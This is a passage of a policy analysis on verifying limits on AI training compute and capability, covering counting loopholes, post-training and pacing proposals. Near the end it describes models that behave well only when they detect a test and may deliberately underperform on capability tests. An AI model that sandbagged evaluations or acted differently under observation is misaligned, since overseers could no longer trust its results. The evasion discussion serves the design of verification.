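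| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed or discarded runs | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if others could reuse the data | Count |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Leave out | Count, unless the teacher was already openly available |

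A developer could also stay under a limit by dividing training among several models and then combining them. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, joined into one mixture-of-experts model. For practicality, they would count only the largest of the ten, though they admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP that used this rule, a developer could legally join ten models trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each. The Commission prevents this by adding the models' totals together.

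A developer could also stop a run, continue it later, and report the parts as separate, shorter runs. Shavit (2023) warns of this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for verifying training rules. He proposes making every run start from random parameters that an inspector can regenerate. This would also rule out legitimate continuations, unless the agreement added the earlier compute to the total.

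Training may also pass from one company to another. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties in the EU only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Three companies in turn could each add 30% of the original compute, nearly doubling the total, without any of them exceeding that threshold. Casper and colleagues worry that a developer could openly release a half-finished model and then build on it as if it were any other freely available resource. They suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so.

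### Declared and undeclared runs in the EU

Erben and colleagues distinguish between cheating by understating the size of a reported run and cheating by not reporting a run at all.

Developers would have to estimate the compute used in each declared run by both methods, and the geometric mean of the two estimates would determine whether the model crosses the threshold. A regulator could make a third estimate from electricity use. A difference of more than a factor of ten between the developer's two estimates would be evidence of a violation. Smaller gaps would prove little, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. All these figures come from the developer, so a developer who falsified them carefully could make them consistent.

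In a close case, the formula used to combine the two estimates could determine whether a training run is legal. Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean in their main text but the harmonic mean in an annex. If the estimates were 0.85 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^24 FLOP, the geometric mean would be 1.006 × 10^24 and the harmonic mean 0.992 × 10^24. Under a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, the run would be illegal using the geometric mean but legal using the harmonic mean.

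Cloud companies, which rent computing power to developers, could provide some outside evidence. Their billing and maintenance records already show how many chips a customer used, for how long and with what network connections. But some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider, and others could spread their work across several providers. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the EU would need other governments' help to get their records.

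To detect undeclared training runs, Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check the identity of large customers, as banks do, and that regulators keep a register of large clusters and their owners. Chip sellers could report large sales. Regulators could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and protect employees who report violations. Satellite images and other intelligence would be a last resort.

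These measures suit the AI Act, which places extra duties on a developer whose model crosses the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and a small error usually means only that a developer files an unnecessary notification or misses a required one. Under a treaty that banned training runs above the threshold, the same error could lead one government to accuse another of cheating.

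### How a verifier could confirm a declared total

Inspectors can sometimes clear a site without knowing its utilisation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the total compute a customer uses is an upper bound on any single run. At full 16-bit speed, 1,000 H100s would need 11.7 days to reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP. If they ran for only ten days, and inspectors could rule out 8-bit training, nobody could have used them alone to break the limit. But a site that runs all year has enough chip time for about 31 such runs, so its owner has to explain what the chips were doing.

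The owner would declare every job, and inspectors would check that these jobs account for all the time the chips were running. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. This is difficult because utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90% across all kinds of AI work, according to Baker and colleagues, and no simple sensor reading shows it.

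Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that the owner ran each declared job as efficiently as possible. In the example, inspectors might decide that a good engineer could have reached 55% utilisation. The declared run would then account for only about 21.5 of the 29.5 days. In the other eight days, the same chips could have performed nearly 4 × 10^23 FLOP of secret work. Inspectors could not tell from the chip-hours alone whether the owner had done secret work or just written slow code. Baker and colleagues also suggest estimating operations from power use, or checking whether changes in power and network traffic over time fit the declared jobs. Both approaches need more research.

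Inspectors also need evidence that the developer really ran the declared job. Shavit's method works as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data, its order and the training settings. It gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of these records, so that it cannot change them later without detection.
2. The chips save fingerprints of the parameters in their memory at random moments. Inspectors later visit a random sample of chips and collect them.
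3. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring saved copies and repeats only the training between them. The result should closely match the later copy, though small hardware variations prevent an exact match.
4. The verifier does this on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world, so that the developer's secrets do not leak.

If the records are genuine, the verifier knows the model's design and can count the tokens, so uncertainty about utilisation no longer affects the estimate. The remaining uncertainty comes from a few per cent of error in the formula and any unsettled questions about what to count. Access to code and data therefore makes the inspectors' estimate more precise, but these may be what a state least wants to show them.

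The method is not yet reliable enough for this purpose. Baker and colleagues describe how a developer could join records from different runs, or submit code that loads finished parameters while appearing to train them. An owner could also exaggerate how much computation a harmless job used, to hide the time spent on a secret one. Random starting parameters and a random data order block many of these tricks, but researchers have tested the defences only in a few experiments and cannot prove that no other attack would work. A random data order is also impossible when the model generates its own data as it trains. Scher and Thiergart think a computing facility that both sides trust would be difficult to achieve.

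### Safety margins and monitored bands

If inspectors cannot measure a training run exactly, an agreement can require developers to stay some distance below the limit. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and a run's true compute could be up to 30% above the inspectors' estimate. Inspectors could then approve only runs estimated below 0.77 × 10^24 FLOP. If the true figure could be twice the estimate, they could approve only runs estimated below 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

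A margin restricts inefficient developers the most. If inspectors had to assume 60% utilisation, they would let 1,000 H100s run for 19.5 days. A developer who achieved 20% would complete only a third of the permitted training in that time.

Shavit's design needs a margin for a different reason. A copy of the parameters saved before the run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, and the verifier is very unlikely to catch a copy saved just after the limit. His method is therefore designed to detect, with high probability, runs at least twice as large as the limit. A verifier who wants to reliably detect runs of 10^24 FLOP has to set the threshold at half that amount. Shavit also argues that missing a smaller violation may not matter much, because models improve slowly as compute increases. This is reasonable if the danger grows gradually,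 but less so if models gain a dangerous capability just above the limit.

A monitored band, like the one between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft, avoids some of the drawbacks of a margin. The band spans a factor of 100, far more than any measurement error discussed here. The example run would pass 10^22 FLOP after about seven hours, so the developer would have had to declare it and get approval before starting. Inspectors would already have the code and data, and could stop the run when it had processed its permitted number of tokens.

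The band also makes mistakes at its lower edge less serious. A developer who estimates 0.9 × 10^22 FLOP but uses 1.2 × 10^22 fails to report a run, but that run is still only about 1/80 of the size that is banned. A wrong estimate near 10^24 matters more, but by then inspectors should have much better evidence than the number of chips and the dates. They would still need the parties to agree in advance on how to count repeated work, synthetic data and teacher models.

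### How much of the problem remains under a halt

If inspectors know utilisation only to within a factor of two, their percentage error is the same at a limit of 10^24 FLOP as at 10^27. But the amount of computation in dispute is a thousand times smaller at the lower limit, and a small excess is less likely to be dangerous if the limit is well below the point where danger begins, as MIRI intends. The same percentage error could matter a great deal under a high limit chosen to allow as much development as seems safe.

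However, many more developers would come close to a low limit than to a high one. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model with only a billion parameters, which took 370,000 H100-hours to train. Assuming 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly two thirds of the MIRI limit. Erben and colleagues warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 FLOP by 2026. Only a few companies could afford a run near 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors could examine each one closely.

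Inspecting the chips would also take more people. Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could detect runs of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Smaller runs leave traces on fewer chips, so inspectors have to sample more chips to find them. By the same method, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would need roughly 2,300 inspectors.

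A halt would make some counting disputes easier to settle and others harder. If developers could use only approved techniques, as in the MIRI draft, the parties could agree on how to count each one and would not have to revise the rules for every new design. But a halt that leaves existing models in use would also let developers use many powerful ones as teachers for new models. If the parties counted a teacher's original training, hardly anyone could lawfully train on data from a frontier model. If they did not count it, developers could transfer much of an old model's ability to a new one without exceeding the limit.

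Under a ban on all training, inspectors would not need to know the utilisation, the precision or the number of tokens, because any training would be a violation. If the chips also had to stay switched off, a power meter could provide much of the evidence, but if they could still run existing models, inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training.

A ban on all training would be hard to maintain without exemptions, because the MIRI draft's definition of training covers spam filters and student exercises as well as frontier models. Governments would probably exempt small runs, and inspectors would then have to measure compute against a numerical limit again. Shavit also notes that unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the runs that his system can detect. Even under a ban on all training, inspectors could not verify that runs below that size had stopped.

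## Post-training, reinforcement learning and inference as gaps in a training cap

If a legal cap on training counts only the first large run, a developer can stop that run at the limit and still improve the model. It can continue with reinforcement learning, fine-tune the model on chosen material or on another model's output, or let the model do more computation each time someone uses it.

### How much a model can gain after the first run

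In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers share their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

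Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
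| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training run and scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. The o3 model had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points more, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the pattern, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

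A compute cap on the first training run would fail in the same way as a limit on loss, because it also doesn't cover anything done afterwards. It could even encourage that later work. According to Faisal, Kaplan warns that developers might respond by pretraining smaller models and training them more heavily afterwards, which could be less safe.

The wider trend fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the index's best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem in long written steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Timing alone is weak evidence of a cause. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is stronger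 evidence because their first training runs hardly differ in quality.

### Reinforcement learning on an existing model

Reinforcement learning works in cycles. The model attempts many problems, such as programming tasks, and a program or another model grades the attempts. The grades are used to update the model, which then makes new attempts.

According to Erben and colleagues, about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute, or roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, went to post-training to improve its reasoning. They note that this share of the compute brought a disproportionately large improvement, but caution that this is a single example.

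Figures for 2026 are less detailed. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026) reports in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, the strongest may have used more, as a reply to the post points out. The figure also doesn't show how the compute was divided between the training stages.

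A cap on any single run could miss this route even if it counted reinforcement learning as training. R1's post-training, counted as a separate run, would stay below a ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

### Why reinforcement learning resembles ordinary use

While the model produces attempts, the chips do inference, just as they would for a paying customer. The work is part of training because the developer later uses the results to change the model.

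Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If a developer trains on every token the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the developer trains on only one attempt in ten, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, or 77%.

Generation can take a larger share of chip time than of operations, because chips often run further below their peak speed when they generate text than when they train. At 10% of peak speed in generation and 40% in training, generation would take 57% of the time even if the developer discarded none of the generated text.

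These proportions matter if an agreement counts only the computation that directly changes parameters. If a developer trains on one attempt in ten, a limit of 10^23 FLOP would permit a project that uses about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP in total. The MIRI draft seems to avoid this problem, because its definition of a training run names reinforcement learning and self-play as examples. But a developer could generate attempts at one site, store them, and train on them months later somewhere else. A company that serves customers already has a large stock of its model's answers, often with ratings, all produced through lawful inference.

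Erben and colleagues would count the computation for a model's attempts at problems in a reinforcement-learning cycle, because the attempts depend on the model's current state. AllenAI has published the method it used to train its model Tülu 405B. Several models, including the one in training, answered a set of prompts. Another model graded the answers, and AllenAI trained on pairs of better and worse ones. Erben and colleagues, however, class these answers and grades as reusable data, so they would not count the computation used to produce them. Whether a model's attempts count towards the total can therefore depend on whether the developer uses them at once or stores them as a dataset.

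Inspectors would have to track where the text went after the chips produced it. They might also look for repeated transfers of parameters, because a developer that runs many cycles must keep sending the updated model back to the machines that generate attempts. A developer could avoid those transfers by collecting all its attempts in one batch, but its later training would then use attempts from an outdated model.

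### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning on worked examples can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B, about 1% of what it had used for pre-training. The estimate depends partly on a guess about how many examples Meta used at each step.

Fine-tuning can greatly improve a small model's performance on a particular task. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Researchers fine-tuned a model of 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data and raised its score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute. Even models with 125 million parameters reached 63%. In earlier work, models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. But the small models seem to lack the larger ones' ability to reason across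 many subjects, so the experiment is better evidence that fine-tuning can add specialised skills with little compute than that it can
add general ability this way.

In distillation, a new model learns from a stronger teacher model, which can supply text or soft labels (its estimated probabilities for each possible next token). Erben and colleagues would count the work of producing soft labels during training, but not the work of producing text that other developers could reuse. A developer could therefore reduce its declared total by asking the teacher for text instead of probabilities.

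A cap on a single training run would cover fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning run reached the limit, and the runs described here are small. It would also exclude the teacher model's original training unless the agreement expressly included it.

### More computation at the moment of use

A model can also give better answers without further training. It can reason for longer, make several attempts and choose the best, or run as many copies that divide a task. OpenAI's o1 was an early model trained with reinforcement learning to benefit from longer reasoning, so the gains from inference and from post-training are hard to separate.

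The extra computation can be large for a single answer but tiny compared with a training run. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. Making twenty attempts of 50,000 tokens each takes a thousand times as much, which is about one seven-millionth of 10^24 FLOP. None of it counts towards a training cap, because the model's parameters don't change.

More inference can also supply material for later training. AlphaGo Zero's network suggested moves, a search program found better ones by exploring possible continuations, and the network then learned from those. A language model's developer can do something similar by letting the model reason at length, keeping the best answers and training the model to reach them more directly. The training itself may use little compute, with most of the total recorded as inference.

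### A separate limit on post-training

The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would have prohibited R1's reasoning stage, which used about eight times the limit, and Meta's fine-tuning of Llama, which used more than three times the limit.

It is less clear which models the limit covers. The treaty text applies it to all post-training, including of new models, but Scher and colleagues say in their notes that they mean it for models that predate the agreement. Negotiators would have to decide whether a developer could use a full 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a new model and then add a large amount of reinforcement learning.

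Inspectors would also have to determine which parameters a run started from. A developer allowed 10^23 FLOP to modify an old model could claim to be pre-training a new one, for which the limit is ten times higher. Shavit proposes that runs start from random parameters that an inspector can regenerate. This would expose the deception, but only if the developer had declared the run.

The draft applies the limit to each run, so inspectors would need to know whether several runs belonged together. Nine runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would add up to slightly more than R1's post-training. Each would exceed the 10^22 FLOP reporting level and so need approval, which inspectors could refuse for the later runs. Runs below the reporting level need no approval. About ninety of them would match R1's post-training, and the draft has no rule for adding them up.

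Even a very small cluster could break the limit. Sixteen H100s, the most an owner may keep without declaring them, could reach it in 73 days using 8-bit numbers or 146 days using 16-bit numbers. A cluster of that size may lack the memory to train the largest models, but many smaller models are available to download.

### Counting a model's whole history

Under Aguirre's cumulative rule, a developer gains nothing by splitting the work into separate runs. To enforce the rule, inspectors must establish which earlier models a model came from, who trained them, and how much computation each stage used. A developer who downloads a model may not have those records, and the original developer may be in another country or may have closed.

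Erben and colleagues also count compute cumulatively, but would let developers leave minor operations out of detailed tracking if together they used less than 20% of the total. A regulator could still ask about them. The exemption makes sense for the EU's rules, which separate models by orders of magnitude of compute. It would work poorly for a ban, because Meta's fine-tuning would fall well below the 20% limit and R1's reasoning stage would be close to it.

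Even a complete count gives every operation the same weight. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a developer could pre-train a model with 10^26 and use nine times as much for reinforcement learning. The cap would limit the total, but the developer could choose the most productive mix. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a tenth of that cap in total, so it would not have restricted them even if inspectors had counted every operation. BackslashN calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. That seems right for caps as high as 10^27. The threshold in the MIRI ban is a thousand times lower, and a model trained with close to 10^26 FLOP would far exceed it.

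Cumulative counting would have a different effect under a low limit. If the ban at 10^24 FLOP counted all the training a model had ever received, any further training of a model that had already used 10^26 FLOP would be illegal. Inspectors would only have to find out whether a model had been modified, not measure by how much. But the rule would also forbid harmless changes, such as adapting a model to a hospital's records.

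### Licensing every improvement

*A Narrow Path* would require a licence for any increase in an existing model's capability. This requirement would cover reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and distillation without anyone having to classify the computation, and it would apply to both R1's reasoning stage and the small mathematics models.

Inspectors would need to establish whether the new version can do more than the old one. They would need access to both versions and would have to test them under the same conditions, including the same amount of computation per answer. They would also need a rule for mixed results. A model that improves at mathematics but gets worse at translation has not clearly become more capable overall, yet the improvement might still be dangerous. Erben and colleagues find that compute predicts performance on individual tasks poorly, so the size of a modification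 would do little to help inspectors decide which modifications to test.

The test also comes after the training, so to prevent a dangerous improvement, a regulator would have to require developers to apply before making any modification that might raise capability, and then judge from their plans. A developer who never applied could do the work on a few chips, without a large training run that inspectors could notice.

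### Limits on inference

Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second would let a 70-billion-parameter model generate about 700 million tokens a second. The limit would restrain very large deployments, but a customer who let the model reason for a thousand times longer than usual would remain far below it.

Speed limits would do little to slow reinforcement learning either. At 10^19 FLOP per second, the lower limit in *A Narrow Path*, a developer could match the computation in R1's entire post-training in about 22 hours.

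To enforce a speed limit, inspectors would have to establish which machines belonged to one system. A thousand copies of a model might be serving unrelated customers or working together on one project, and the chips would be equally busy. A limit on the computation spent on each task would be tighter, but a user could divide a task among several accounts, and inspectors might have to read requests and answers to detect this. Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference would require more invasive measures than their draft contains.

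### Starting from the strongest existing models

A halt that lets existing models run rules out a larger initial training run for a new model. Developers could still use post-training, reinforcement learning and inference to get more from the strongest models available when the halt takes effect. Under the MIRI draft, some of those models would have been trained with a hundred times as much compute as any new model could be. Anyone trying to evade the agreement would probably modify an old model instead of training a new one.

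Erben and colleagues say that later techniques need sufficient pre-training to be effective, and a halt would not undo the pre-training already done. The scores for o1 and o3 suggest that models can keep improving after one round of reinforcement learning, since o3 gained a further 6.5 points with almost the same pre-training loss. Nobody knows how much more today's models could gain. MIRI acknowledges that the effects of post-training and inference compute on performance are much less certain than those of pre-training.

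The draft also leaves people free to find better ways to use existing models, because its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that leave the parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Scher and colleagues accept this because they want to preserve the benefits of current AI and do not think the models of 2025 are dangerous enough to require controls on inference. However, they warn that a discovery that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference could threaten the agreement with little notice. Their judgement depends on when the halt begins, because each year of delay adds stronger models to those that remain in use.

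Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a stage like R1's post-training would be lawful, and inspectors would only have to include it in the total. Under the MIRI draft, it would be a violation. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete it in about 19 days and would pass the legal limit in less than two and a half days. The model being improved could be one that anyone may lawfully download and run.

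## Capability thresholds and limits on the pace of progress

To cover post-training, the drafters of a compute limit have to foresee each technique and decide how to count it. They could avoid this by limiting what models can do, however developers achieve it. An agreement might set a level of ability no model may exceed, or it might restrict how fast models improve, which many people in the industry began calling "pacing" in 2026. Inspectors would then spend less time counting operations and more time testing models and checking how companies use them.

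### The case for limiting capability

Supporters of capability thresholds want to restrict the abilities that cause harm. A model that can break into a power grid's control systems is equally dangerous whether its training took 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. A capability threshold would cover both cases without restricting a very large run that produced a harmless model, and nobody would have to tighten it as algorithms improved.

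Kaplan argues that total training compute is a much worse guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss, because better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. The Chinese news outlet 机器之心 reports this argument from his December text in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach. A commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also prefers loss to compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

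### Proposals from 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing this work. The signatories included Pachocki, Kaplan and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The statement does not specify a limit or a measure of progress, so inspectors would have nothing to check yet.

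A few days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, offered four options in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). They wrote mainly about American regulation but think the options could also work internationally.

| Option | Rule | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies may not improve frontier models, including internal ones, and might have to spend all their compute on inference | Whether any compute goes to other work |
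| Compute allocation | For example, at least 70% of compute goes to inference for outside users and 25% to safety work that the company publishes | How the company divides its compute, what it publishes, and how capable its models are |
| Older models only | Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months | When each model finished training and what the company uses it for |
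| Maximum risk | For example, a company may cause less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month | Outside assessors' estimates of the risk |

Under the example figures for compute allocation, a company would have 5% of its compute left for everything else. Auditors would check that the company had published the code and outputs of its safety projects, and would not have to judge whether those projects also advanced capabilities. Having to publish would discourage the company from labelling capabilities work as safety work. The government would measure progress with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index and adjust the required shares of compute. Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best system in principle, but think its subjective assessments make it more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

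In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. The plan explicitly does not halt training or technical progress. Each frontier company would give these embedded evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any such commitment and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

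Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep going at full speed. The same article reports Anthropic's view that a pause would need a credible way to show that the leading companies had slowed.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation in November that would include a speed limit on AI-driven AI research. Under the terms quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend that period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

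Lifland estimates that the longer wait, if it began in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. These are median results from a very uncertain model, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it would apply to every small improvement. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, whereas Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security, while Lifland sees more promise in capping the compute that companies use for AI research.

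In December, Kaplan answered Pachocki's proposal for common limits based partly on pretraining loss. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three related measures: the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute.

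### How a developer could distort a loss limit

A limit on loss misses capability gained through reinforcement learning, as the scores for GPT-4o and o3 showed. It also gives developers a reason to make their loss look worse than it is. Loss is the average of −log p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that always assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable.

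Auditors would easily notice a missing letter. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions subtler methods that could raise the loss without harming the finished model, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding another training objective. These would cost the developer almost nothing, because customers do not pay for low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and Kaplan thinks auditors would find a lie more easily.

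Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. If a company changed how it splits text into tokens, even honest experts might disagree about whether it was gaming the loss limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because they expect auditors to catch the worst abuses and improve the standard over time.

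Comparing companies would also require a shared test. Faisal reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily provide a common dataset.

### Checking a waiting period

If a model finishes training on 1 March, its developer could start using it for AI research on 30 May under a 90-day wait, or on 1 December under a nine-month wait. Inspectors would need to know when training ended, whether the model was significantly more capable than its predecessor, and what the developer had used it for during the wait.

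The end of training may be hard to establish, because post-training can continue for months and an unfinished copy may already be useful. A company could also improve a model in many small steps, none of them significant alone.

Deciding what counts as AI research is harder still. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. He wants a rule that allows such work but forbids AI systems from building their successors without human involvement.

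In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to draw a similar line for compute. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to escape it, and that experts would mostly apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet both conditions, but it would restrict safety research and services to customers. They therefore allow exceptions, but would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. The temporary pause that Lifland and colleagues describe needs fewer such distinctions, and they present it as the simplest of their options. Auditors would still have to make sure that nobody used the permitted inference to generate training data.

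### Scores close to a capability limit

A general capability threshold needs a scale that stays useful as models improve. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, meaning models score too highly for the test to tell them apart. Epoch AI's index allows comparisons over a longer period.

Suppose an agreement barred models that scored above 180 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model at the start of December 2026, scored 179.4 and would be allowed, while an internal model from November scored 186.3 and would be barred. But the scores are not precise enough to show whether a model as close to the limit as Fable 5.2 is above or below it.

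On Epoch AI's own version of the index, the 90% confidence interval for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7. It overlaps with the interval for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released more than three months later, which runs from 142.6 to 147.3. Scores also differ between versions of the index, with o3 scoring 149 on Anthropic's and 147.1 on Epoch AI's. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the difference between the two o3 scores is about seven weeks of progress.

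The parties would also have to agree on test conditions. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones, so the comparison between the companies is not exact. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are. Under a capability limit, developers would instead have an incentive to make their models look less capable than they are.

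### What a test cannot establish

MIRI objects to capability limits because developers learn what a model can do only after training it. Anthropic's best internal score rose from 181.8 in September to 186.3 in November. A developer aiming for a limit between those figures could overshoot it by several points, and by the time anyone tested the model, its weights would exist and someone could copy them.

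Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing copies of the model during training and requiring the developer to stop well below the limit. Pachocki favours loss partly because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast a model's strength, but says it gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Capability tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. A model that designs a working cyberattack has that ability, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have needed a better prompt, other tools or more time. This makes an agreement that forbids an ability hard to verify, because inspectors would have to confirm that no model has it.

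Further training can reveal some hidden abilities, but the evaluator needs access to the weights and enough compute to train the model. The MIRI draft would class this as post-training, although it allows exemptions for safety evaluations.

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. If it behaved well only when it detected signs of a test, its good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

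Test scores are hard to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. On Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence that stronger pretrained models are easier to align, but acknowledges that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which might partly explain its better score. A model that recognised a capability test might deliberately do badly, or its developer might have trained it to.

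### Proving which model the evaluators tested

Even a sound test is useless to a treaty if the developer submits the wrong model. Scher and Thiergart divide the problem into making sure that evaluators have the right model, keeping both sides' secrets safe, and making the tests themselves effective. For the first two, they suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only approved code. Nvidia sells chips with a version of this feature. An evaluation could work as follows:

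1. The developer and the verifier approve the code that will run the model and the tests.
2. The developer loads the weights into the protected area, and the chip records a digital fingerprint of the weights and code.
3. The chip runs the tests and releases the results. The verifier does not see the weights, and the developer does not see the test questions.
4. The verifier compares the fingerprint with those from chips that train the model or serve it to users.

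Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions to be available soon, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. This is a serious limitation because the inspected state owns the chips and can take them apart. They also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could run the evaluation, if one became possible.

A matching fingerprint shows that the tested model is also running on the chips that the verifier checked. It does not show what is running on other chips or whether the developer has a stronger, undeclared model. To be confident about every copy in use, Scher and Thiergart would keep the weights inside one highly secure data centre and monitor it closely. A verifier would also need to know how users run the model, since the same weights can achieve more with better tools or more computation per answer.

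Embedded evaluators might learn about undeclared models from staff and internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers some evidence of what such access can achieve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what it meant.

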